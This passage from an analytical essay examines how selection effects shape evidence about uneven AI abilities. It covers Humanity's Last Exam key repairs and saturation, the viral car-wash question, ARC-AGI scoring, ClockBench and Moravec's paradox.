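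The repaired items were also easier than the rest, especially for weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of them but only 24% of the unchanged ones. This is expected if some keys were wrong, because an easy question could pass the gate when models' correct answers were marked wrong. One repaired item asked about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the larger model accepts a draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than always", because of small numerical differences in hardware, and the corrected answer is "always".

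A less flattering explanation for the same numbers is that they reflect how the items were selected. Models helped to find the faulty items and propose repairs, so the items that changed were partly those on which the models' answers had differed from the key. This makes the "before" score low and the "after" score high. An error that the models shared with the key would have been harder to notice. Experts had the final say over every repair, which limits the bias but may not remove it.

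The repairs raised scores most in physics and biology, and less in chemistry and computer science. Anyone who had used the original exam to compare a model's abilities across subjects would have mistaken part of this difference for unevenness in the model. The repairs also made GPT-5.2 look less overconfident. Its calibration error on the changed items fell from 63 points to 28, because many of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

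### From 8% to 74%

Scores rose quickly after the launch. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text questions in Alibaba's February 2026 tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The newest score may be close to the highest that a model can get by answering correctly. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver would get about 85%. The *HLE-Verified* results support a similar or slightly lower limit. On the changed items, the original keys gave the models between 17% and 40% as much credit as the corrected keys did. If the same held for a perfect solver, it would get all of the unchanged 74% of the exam and between 4 and 10 points from the rest, totaling 78% to 84%. Errors among the unsettled questions would lower this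 limit. Faults in the exam could therefore account for more than half of the 26 points that Claude Fable 5.2 missed.

The rise is good evidence that most of the weaknesses HLE revealed in January 2025 were real and temporary. Models now correctly answer a large majority of questions that several leading models had failed, and neither chance failures during filtering nor corrections to the answer key could explain more than a modest part of that change. The low launch scores gave almost no indication of how long the weaknesses would last.

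It is much harder to infer how fast AI improved. Scores on filtered tests tend to rise quickly, for the reasons given earlier, so a gain of 66 points in 22 months doesn't mean that models improved at that rate on academic questions in general. Part of the gain may also come from search and calculation tools, which the launch models didn't use. The public questions and their answers have also been available since the launch, and developers may aim their training at well-known benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately for this reason. Comparing scores on the public and private questions would help show how much this matters.

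Phan and colleagues say that a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

HLE is not unusual in having a short useful life. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. By this they mean that the best models are too close together to tell apart and near the highest scores anyone has achieved. Their index compares the gap between the best model's score s₁ and the fifth-best model's score s₅ with the standard error of that gap:

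S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

S is close to 1 when the models are effectively tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. For the five highest original scores in the *HLE-Verified* tests, which range from 30.0% to 40.4%, S is about 0.33. Akhtar and colleagues would call this moderate saturation.

That seems high for a test on which the best model failed more than half the questions and led the fifth-best by 10 points. It is high because Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. About 2,150 text questions therefore count as 46. With the full number, the 10-point gap would be about seven standard errors and S would be practically zero. When they tested this choice, benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their finding that nearly half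 are saturated therefore depends a good deal on the formula.

They also found that expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate, while keeping the test data private made no clear difference. HLE has both expert authors and a private set, so on this evidence the expert authorship should have done more to delay saturation. Both findings are tentative. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and the comparison between expert-curated benchmarks and others is confounded by age, since older benchmarks are more often saturated whatever their design.

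The makers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions, for when models reach the limit that faulty answers set on the original exam. They have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. This can't be compared directly with the 74.2%, which came from a different model on a different set of questions. Removing faulty questions raises scores and removing easy ones lowers them, so even the same model could score higher or lower on HLE-Diamond than on the original exam.

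## Lists of simple failures: what gets collected and shared

Humanity's Last Exam states the rule used to select its questions. The AI failures that most people can name became known without such a rule. Someone asked a chatbot an easy question, got a ridiculous answer and posted a screenshot. Other people shared it, and writers copied it into lists of things that AI still can't do.

### The missing denominator

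Suppose people ask a chatbot a million easy questions and it gets 0.1% of them wrong. That makes 1,000 wrong answers, each of which could become a screenshot. The people who received the other 999,000 answers had no reason to post them. A far worse chatbot that failed half of 2,000 questions could produce just as many screenshots. Nobody recorded the number of attempts, so a reader can't calculate the failure rates that would tell the two chatbots apart.

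Lists need even fewer failures. Twenty good examples are enough for an article, and a chatbot that erred once in every 50,000 questions would make that many errors in the same million questions.

People also choose which errors to share, and they find a mistake that no child would make funnier than one about an obscure tax rule. Even if a chatbot made most of its errors on questions that people also find hard, the errors that spread would mostly be about easy things. AI abilities count as jagged when AI fails at tasks where people succeed, so sharing selects for apparent jaggedness more directly than a filter that ignores human performance.

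For some famous failures, the error rate would be easy to measure. To find out how badly a model counts letters, a researcher can draw 1,000 words from a dictionary and count the errors. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, quote GPT-4 Turbo finding five L's in "LOLLAPALOOZA", which has four. Some weakness at counting letters is unsurprising, because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, but one word doesn't show how large the weakness is. Similarly, a researcher could test 1,000 random pairs of decimals instead of only asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The error rate might differ from the rate on that famous pair, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 when the numbers are dates or software versions.

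### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that all four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question spread quickly. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Felix Wunderlich describes people pasting it into chatbots and sharing screenshots of mostly wrong answers. Different people got different results, and saved memories and personal settings may have influenced the replies. Wunderlich works at Opper, a start-up that gives developers access to many AI models through one gateway, so he could run the question properly. He published the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*.

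Each model received the original wording with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose "walk". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The repeats test how much of the first result was luck. The 42 models that had first answered "walk" were right in only 24 of their 420 further runs, or 6%. The 11 that had answered "drive" were right in 82 of 110, or 75%. Failures therefore repeated more often than successes, and regression to the mean explains little of the original finding. One of the lucky successes was Perplexity's Sonar, which had answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten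 reruns it gave the same reasoning but answered "walk".

The results also show that a chatbot's name is not enough to identify which model failed. Of the nine Anthropic models, only Claude Opus 4.6 said drive on the first run, and it did so in all ten reruns. The other eight said walk on the first run. A screenshot of an answer from Claude often doesn't show which model produced it.

Wunderlich at first thought that any human "instinctively knows" the answer. Through Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, he gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% said drive. That was a higher rate than 46 of the 53 models achieved, but much lower than he had expected. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation among people is √(0.715 × 0.285), or 0.45. A model that never says drive is then 1.6 standard deviations below the average person, and one that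 always does is 0.6 above. Many models therefore do worse than the average person on this question, but by less than the jokes implied. People who took longer over it might have done better.

News reports soon introduced errors. Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), a Japanese article, gave GPT-5's success rate as 30%, although the model had succeeded in seven of ten runs. In Romania, Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* wrongly said that the models had not faced a forced choice. TechRider's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI* cited Mediafax, repeated the false claim and marked it as important.

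### Distance and goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated which part of the question produces the wrong answer. They used six models that anyone can download, set the distance at 100 metres, and measured each model's preference as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. All six preferred walking. Their scores ran from 2.2, which means odds of about nine to one, to 13.8, or about a million to one.

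The researchers then masked or replaced one part of the question at a time and recorded how far s moved. Changing the distance pushed every model toward driving. Changing the goal, which was to get the car washed, had almost no effect or made walking even more likely. The size of the distance effect was 8.7 to 38 times the size of the goal effect.

These ratios are fragile because they divide by the goal's effect, which is small. If the distance moves s by 20 and the goal moves it by 1, the ratio is 20. If another wording halves the goal's effect, the ratio doubles to 40, although the model relies on distance as much as before. In one of the six models, the goal's effect varied more than sixfold between paraphrases, while the distance effect varied 2.3-fold. In a revised version of the paper, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 19 under neutral wording, and Li and colleagues draw only a qualitative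 conclusion, that "the cue sets the decision and the constraint only shifts it".

A second experiment supports that conclusion better than the ratio does. Li and colleagues compared the car wash with a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop depends on the distance, but the right answer for the car wash is always to drive. All six models nevertheless switched from recommending walking to recommending driving when the car wash was somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres away, following much the same S-shaped curve as for the coffee shop.

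A right answer can therefore hide the same weakness. Opper's *I want to wash my car* includes a poll of 46 models with the car wash 8,500 metres away, and 44 of them answered "drive". The reason in Amazon's Nova Lite's output was that walking so far would take too long. If Kévin had asked about a car wash that far away, he would have had no wrong answer to share.

The models seem to know that a car wash needs a car. To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, 500 questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, often conflicts with an unstated requirement. They counted a question as solved only if a model answered it correctly all ten times. A small hint, such as emphasis on "my car", raised the average score of 14 models from 59% to 75%. *BrainBench* (2026) also attributes the errors to knowledge that models have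 but don't apply. Models averaged 40% on its brainteasers about hidden physical constraints.

Whether they apply it can depend on text unrelated to cars. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 runs when the question came with a short framework for reasoning. When that framework was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered "drive" in 6 of 20 runs with one version and in none with another. Chatbot products add instructions that users don't see, so a screenshot may partly reflect those instructions.

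### Collections with a method

Some researchers have turned simple failures into tests. Williams and Huckle wrote 30 questions, such as whether Edinburgh is to the left or right of someone in London who faces west. SimpleBench consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) uses a single puzzle, which says that Alice has N brothers and M sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

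| Collection | How items got in | Repeats and variants | People | Best or typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Easy Problems* | at least one of seven models failed | randomness switched off | 86% (14 people) | 38% (GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) |
| SimpleBench | intended to be easy for people and hard for models | five runs per question | 83.7% (nine people) | 81.9% (Claude Fable, November 2026) |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | one puzzle template | four sets of numbers, 60 runs each | described as easy | GPT-4 ranged from about 0% to about 100% |

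The entry rule for *Easy Problems* is looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because it rejects only questions that all seven models solve. If each model solved 80% of the candidate questions and their failures were unrelated, the rule would reject 21% of the candidates, and each model would still score 75% on the rest. Real failures overlap, so the rule would reject more questions and lower the scores further. But most of the selection probably happened earlier, when Williams and Huckle chose to write questions in areas where models were already known to fail.

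One of Williams and Huckle's methods was to alter a famous puzzle so that the usual answer no longer applied. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host opens a losing door before offering the contestant a chance to switch, and switching improves the odds. In their version the host does not open a door, which removes the advantage of switching. Claude 3 Opus answered as if it had been given the famous version and recommended switching.

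Other questions are less convincing. Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many are subjective or have several good answers, citing a request for a sentence without any words that appear in the Bible. Many people would fail that question too. Ambiguity may also explain part of the low scores. When the models could ask clarifying questions first, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 38% to 52%, although the replies it received may have contained hints. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo's original score runs from 23% to 55%.

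SimpleBench is larger and has stayed in use. *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% in November 2025. A year later the best score was 1.8 points below the human baseline. The evidence no longer supports a clear human lead, although SimpleBench still describes people as outperforming every model. With 213 questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the human baseline comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions.

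The Alice puzzle is much narrower than either collection, but it provides the best evidence about one weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues complain that many anecdotal reports of failures did not control the conditions or rule out ambiguous wording. They changed only the numbers in the puzzle, which should not affect its difficulty. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister, so a screenshot of either version alone would have been badly misleading. They ran each version 60 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

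The study also included control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models handled these well, so trouble with arithmetic or words like "sister" could not explain the failures. The newest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, still varied widely in accuracy across versions of the puzzle with different numbers.

Researchers build newer collections by searching for failures automatically. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that prompt a calculation. A strong model attempts each candidate request. If it notices the impossible premise, another model rewrites the request to hide the premise better, and the strong model tries again. The researchers keep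 up to five failures for each scenario, favouring the more severe ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the requests, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The 1,145 requests are also not all independent, since they could be based on as few as 229 scenarios.

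### What a repeated failure proves

People who collect failures can fairly reply that they don't need a random sample to prove a weakness. One failure is enough if it recurs when someone repeats or rewords the question. The car-wash question meets that standard. In Wunderlich's test, 33 models failed it all ten times, and the six models that Li and colleagues studied closely failed every paraphrase. The Alice puzzle meets it too, though the weakness appears only with some numbers.

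But the proof doesn't show how common the failure is. If a model misses half of all hidden requirements like the one in the car-wash question, it misleads users once in 200 requests when one request in 100 contains such a requirement, and once in 20,000 when one in 10,000 does. All the results above are compatible with either figure, because the researchers wrote their questions to contain the conflict. Measuring how often the failure happens would take a sample of users' actual requests.

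The harm from such failures is just as uncertain. Someone who follows the bad car wash advice will notice the missing car before any harm is done. Li and colleagues worry about more serious cases with the same structure, such as advice to wait because a symptom is mild. Wunderlich asks how models that fail this question can handle business logic. These concerns are reasonable, but a question that became famous because models fail it is weak evidence about their performance on medical or business tasks that weren't chosen for that reason.

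Some of the apparent failures also come from how the test scores answers. In one of Opper's later polls, GPT-5.5 recommended walking to the car wash first to check availability or pay, then moving the car when it was time to wash it. The plan is odd, but it gets the car washed. A forced choice between walking and driving would count it as a failure, just like leaving the car at home.

A repeated failure also doesn't show how long the weakness will last. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a June 2026 poll of 35 models, 22 still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In July, Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* recorded "drive" answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, each with the explanation that the car had to be at the car wash.

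These polls take one answer from each model, so they have the same weakness as the first screenshots. Grok 4 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs but answered "walk" in the June poll. GPT-5.5 answered "drive" in the June poll, "walk" in the poll where it suggested paying first, and "drive" in another poll, where all seven models gave that answer. The newest models have probably improved on this question, but one answer from each isn't enough to calculate a failure rate.

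### Repairs to famous questions

Fame can also bias the evidence the other way, by making models look more capable than they are. Once a question has spread, its answer appears in text that later models train on or find by searching the web, and developers have a reason to fix the failure. In the June poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro identified the question as the "car wash test" and cited web pages about it, and Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". Both also gave the right reason, so they may have worked out the answer and not only recognised the question. But success on a famous question is no longer good evidence of how models do on questions that few people have seen.

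The revised version of *The Model Says Walk* tests models on such questions. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, with a hidden requirement in only one scenario of each pair, and 22 people checked the answers. They tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. When the requirement was that some object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. On a question about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

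The data don't establish that developers fixed the car wash question without fixing similar ones, such as the tyre shop question, because the models that did badly on the new questions had not necessarily learned the old one. GPT-5.4, for example, was right in only 47% of its answers when an object had to be present, but it had also failed the car wash question in Opper's June poll by answering "walk". To show a narrow fix, a single model would have to reliably pass the famous question and fail fresh versions of it.

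Claude Opus 4.6 passed all ten of Wunderlich's runs of the famous question, but it gave ten right answers out of ten on only 68% of the Heuristic Override Benchmark. A repair is an unlikely explanation for the perfect score, because Wunderlich published his test within days of the Mastodon post. The benchmark also covers many other kinds of requirement, so the comparison shows only that a model can pass the famous question and still fail related ones.

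A fix can also overcorrect. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will be wrong when the errand is to pick up a gift card there, because walking is fine. In the paired scenarios, models acted on the hidden requirement in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases where it no longer applied. A model with this habit would still do well on a test that includes only the trick version.

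The same problem can make a failed fix look successful. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions the instruction was meant to help with, where the hidden requirement applied. The whole gain came from questions where the requirement had been removed.

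## Choosing tasks that people find easy and machines find hard

The car-wash question became famous because one person happened to ask it. Some researchers look for such tasks deliberately, and they choose the task before anyone writes a test item. If a designer chooses clock reading because models are known to be bad at it, the test will still show models doing worse than people even if the designer draws the clocks at random and discards none.

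### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about such tasks comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but far harder, and perhaps impossible, to get them to see and move as well as a one-year-old child. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has built a billion years of experience into the sensory and motor parts of the brain, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

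The claim now has several versions. Morris and colleagues stay close to the original and say that reasoning took little computation compared with perception. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, writes that a task's difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. In the popular version, which is stronger, whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and whatever is easy for people is hard for AI. If that were true, anyone could predict what AI will do next from what people find hardest.

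Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the popular version of the paradox. Testing it would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI. He argues that researchers who endorse the paradox have a biased sample in mind, because they are interested in only two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

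| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring an image's brightness, playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve thousands of these without comment. | Playing soccer. People prove that it can be done, so it makes a good test of progress. |
| Hard for people | Searching the web. It makes people more productive, so companies invest in it. | Predicting stock prices or hit songs. There is almost no progress to discuss. |

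If researchers ignore the top-left and bottom-right cells, the remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI will then appear strongly negatively correlated, however they are related across all tasks.

Narayanan counts NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, as hard for both people and AI. They are hard in the worst case, but computers routinely solve examples far larger than any person could, so many of them belong with web search as hard for people and easy for AI. A bigger weakness is that he gives examples for each cell but no counts. This leaves both the paradox and his conclusion that it reflects what researchers find worth working on untested.

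Narayanan also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, a claim that now looks wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*. Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof, and he does accept that AI does well where feedback is exact. His argument about selection doesn't depend on whether he is right about reasoning.

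Memory could create the same false pattern even if researchers studied every kind of task equally. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody is surprised when a computer adds two numbers correctly or fails to forecast a war. A computer that wins at chess but can't pick up the pieces is memorable, so it comes to mind when someone asks what computers are good at.

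### From +0.6 to −0.67

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 100 tasks, and difficulty for people usually matches difficulty for machines. Suppose also that people discuss every mismatched task but only 5% of the matching ones.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Tasks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 40 | 2 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 10 | 10 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 10 | 10 |
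| Hard for both | 40 | 2 |
| Correlation between the two difficulties | +0.60 | −0.67 |

When the cells are symmetrical like this, the correlation is

r = (s·m − x) / (s·m + x)

where m is the number of tasks in each matching cell, x is the number in each mismatched cell, and s is the share of matching tasks that people discuss. With all the tasks, r = (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. With 5% of the matching ones, r = (2 − 10) / (2 + 10) = −0.67. The correlation reaches zero when s is 25%. If researchers wrote about a quarter of the matching tasks and readers remembered a fifth of those, the two filters together would leave 5%.

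Statisticians call a variable that depends on two others a collider. Here the collider is whether people discuss a task, which depends on how hard the task is for people and how hard it is for machines. Looking only at discussed tasks changes the relationship between the two difficulties. Of the 50 tasks that are easy for people, 20% are hard for machines, but the share rises to 83% among the 12 of them that people discuss.

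Selection can exaggerate the share of mismatched tasks only if some exist. If x is zero, r stays at +1 however few of the matching tasks people discuss. If each mismatched cell holds one task and each matching cell holds 49, discussing only 5% of the matching tasks lowers r from 0.96 to 0.42, which is still positive. The 20 mismatched tasks in the original example are real, and a machine with that profile is uneven by human standards even though the correlation across all tasks is positive. The argument therefore weakens the claim that people and machines have opposite strengths much more than it weakens the claim that AI is jagged.

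A single correlation between human and machine difficulty may also be the wrong summary. Most people can multiply one-digit numbers in their heads and almost none can multiply ten-digit ones, but a calculator does both instantly. Longer multiplications take more work for both people and machines, so their difficulties rise together. But the range from easy to impossible for a person may be a tiny part of the range over which machines improve. If so, at any given time, nearly all problems of a given type will be trivial for a machine, or nearly all will be impossible. On this view, mismatches between whole types of task are common and would show up in a fair sample too.

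The mismatches also change over time. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that people then stopped citing vision as an example. A list of current examples will always support the paradox if people remove the tasks that machines now do well.

### ARC-AGI: a series that moves with the gap

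The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, removes such tasks by policy. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. This gap by definition changes as AI improves, so the foundation releases a new version when AI catches up.

| Version | Task | Early AI score | Recent AI score |
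|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infer a rule from a few coloured grids | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | the same, with several steps of reasoning | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | work out how to win a game without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The scores come from different kinds of contest, so only the broad pattern matters. Both ARC-AGI-2 scores come from winning entries in the foundation's annual competition. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 a model with a favourable set-up went from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months. Someone who looked only at the newest version at each point would have seen AI failing at supposedly easy puzzles in 2020, in 2025 and in early 2026, and might have concluded that little had changed.

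Faisal reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Its launch scores will probably be low too, since the foundation is again looking for tasks AI can't do. If its designers ever fail to find any, that would be good evidence that the gap has closed.

ARC-AGI-3 also filters its tasks by testing them on people. Each of its 135 games, which the foundation calls environments, has several levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. Designers revised or dropped the rest. On this basis, the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the environments.

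Two out of ten is a low bar for "easy for humans", the name the foundation gives this threshold. If one person in five could solve an environment, the chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

An environment that 80% of people fail therefore has a better than even chance of passing, and designers can revise it and try again if it doesn't pass.

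ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments. People completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one environment solved it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The private environments, which decide the official scores, are harder for both people and AI, so the human completion rate on those is probably lower. But players who failed typically stopped after about six minutes, well before the 20-minute limit, and some might have succeeded with more patience.

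The launch figures of 100% for people and under 1% for AI also measure different things. The human figure is the share of environments that at least two people completed. The AI score depends on how efficiently one model plays. For each level that the model completes, its score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

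momom2, a commenter on an AI forum, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get a dramatic result. This is too harsh, since the foundation published its rules and much of its data. But the complaint about the human baseline is fair, because people who failed a level do not count toward it. Readers can easily be misled. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that humans reliably score above 90%. The average player in the public data must have scored less than that. Even someone who misses only the last of ten levels can score at most 82%, and 58% of plays ended without a full solve.

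Even allowing for the unusual scoring, people were clearly better than the models at launch. The foundation stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as the median person, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. The best launch score was 0.5%, which means that model completed no more than about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

How much better people do than models depends on the scale. If each public play counts as a pass or a fail, people average 0.42 with a standard deviation of √(0.42 × 0.58), or 0.49. A model that completed none of these environments would be 0.86 standard deviations below the human average, and one that completed all of them would be 1.17 above. Readers who saw "100%" and "under 1%" would have imagined a much larger gap.

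By September 2026, these games had become a strength for AI. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved between moves, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

Choosing a task type can also change what later models are good at, because developers may train on it. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Success on the famous task may then not extend to similar ones, as with the car-wash question.

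### Reading clocks

ClockBench is the source of the clock-reading result in Stanford's AI Index. Alek Safar built it on the "easy for humans, hard for AI" approach of ARC-AGI and SimpleBench, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. It has 720 questions on 180 specially made clocks, which come in different orientations and sometimes use Roman numerals.

| Results | Best model | People | Gap in points |
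|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 13.3% | 89.1% | 75.8 |
| Later leaderboard | 39.4% | 90.7% | 51.3 |
| AI Index, April 2026 | 50.1% | 90.1% | 40.0 |

The gap has shrunk by nearly half, and more capable models have come out since April. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the best model in the last row as GPT-5.4 High, a predecessor of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The 50.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well today's best models read clocks.

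A separate study by researchers at the Technical University of Madrid, which IPTC (2026) describes, also found that models often failed to tell the time from pictures of clocks, so the weakness is not just a quirk of Safar's designs. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists GPT-5 Chat at 32.8% and GPT-5 Pro, a version built for harder problems, at 11.1%. An open model from Alibaba beat both of them and Gemini 3 Pro. This ranking does not match the models' general ability, so clock reading probably depends on something specific in how each model was built or trained.

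The evidence on human performance is more limited. The first test used only five people, which is enough to show that adults can usually read these clocks but too few to estimate how much their performance varies. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate a reliable z-score for the jaggedness index.

The AI Index then made its own selection when it set clock reading beside a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. R&D World, a trade publication, lists other results from the same report. On MMMU, a test with diagrams and charts, the best models came within 0.4 points of the best human experts. On a test of replicating astrophysics papers, which most people would find extremely hard, the best systems scored below 20%. In neither case did AI do badly at something people find easy. A reader who remembers only the medal and the clock remembers one example of AI doing well at something people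 find hard and one of AI doing badly at something they find easy, but none of the other results.

### A task chosen to be outside the frontier

The results of the experiment that gave jaggedness its name also depended on which tasks the researchers chose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 consultants work with or without GPT-4. Some worked on a set of tasks that the researchers considered within AI's abilities, and others on a single business problem chosen because it was outside those abilities. On that problem, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who did not.

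This is strong evidence that AI can mislead skilled people. The researchers assigned consultants to the conditions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who used AI. But the 19-point gap is between people with AI and people without it, so it does not measure how far the AI trailed people. The gap depends on both how wrong the AI was and how readily consultants trusted it, since a consultant who ignored a bad suggestion would have lost nothing.

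It also comes from one task that the researchers picked for this purpose. If they had picked a problem slightly further inside AI's abilities, the difference might have been zero or positive. The experiment is a good illustration of how poorly a task's apparent difficulty predicts whether AI can do it, but one hand-picked failure can't show how often consultants would meet such tasks. Estimating that would require a sample of their ordinary work.

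### The same test applied to people

People's abilities would look uneven too if someone built a test from tasks chosen because people fail them. One item could show two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outward at its ends and the other with arrowheads pointing inward. Most people see the second line as longer, though a program that counts pixels would measure them as equal. Another item could be to find the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. If the test also included multiplying ten-digit numbers and recalling a 50-digit number after one glance, an educated adult would fail most of it.

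The jaggedness index gives the same result if machines supply the baseline. The 14 highest-ranked models on the older ClockBench leaderboard average 16.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. People score 90.7%, which is 7.9 standard deviations above that average, and the index clips this to 3. If the second task is ten-digit multiplication without paper, people score close to zero and the computers they are compared with are almost always right, so people's z-score is clipped to −3. With these two tasks, J is 3, the highest possible value and twice the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

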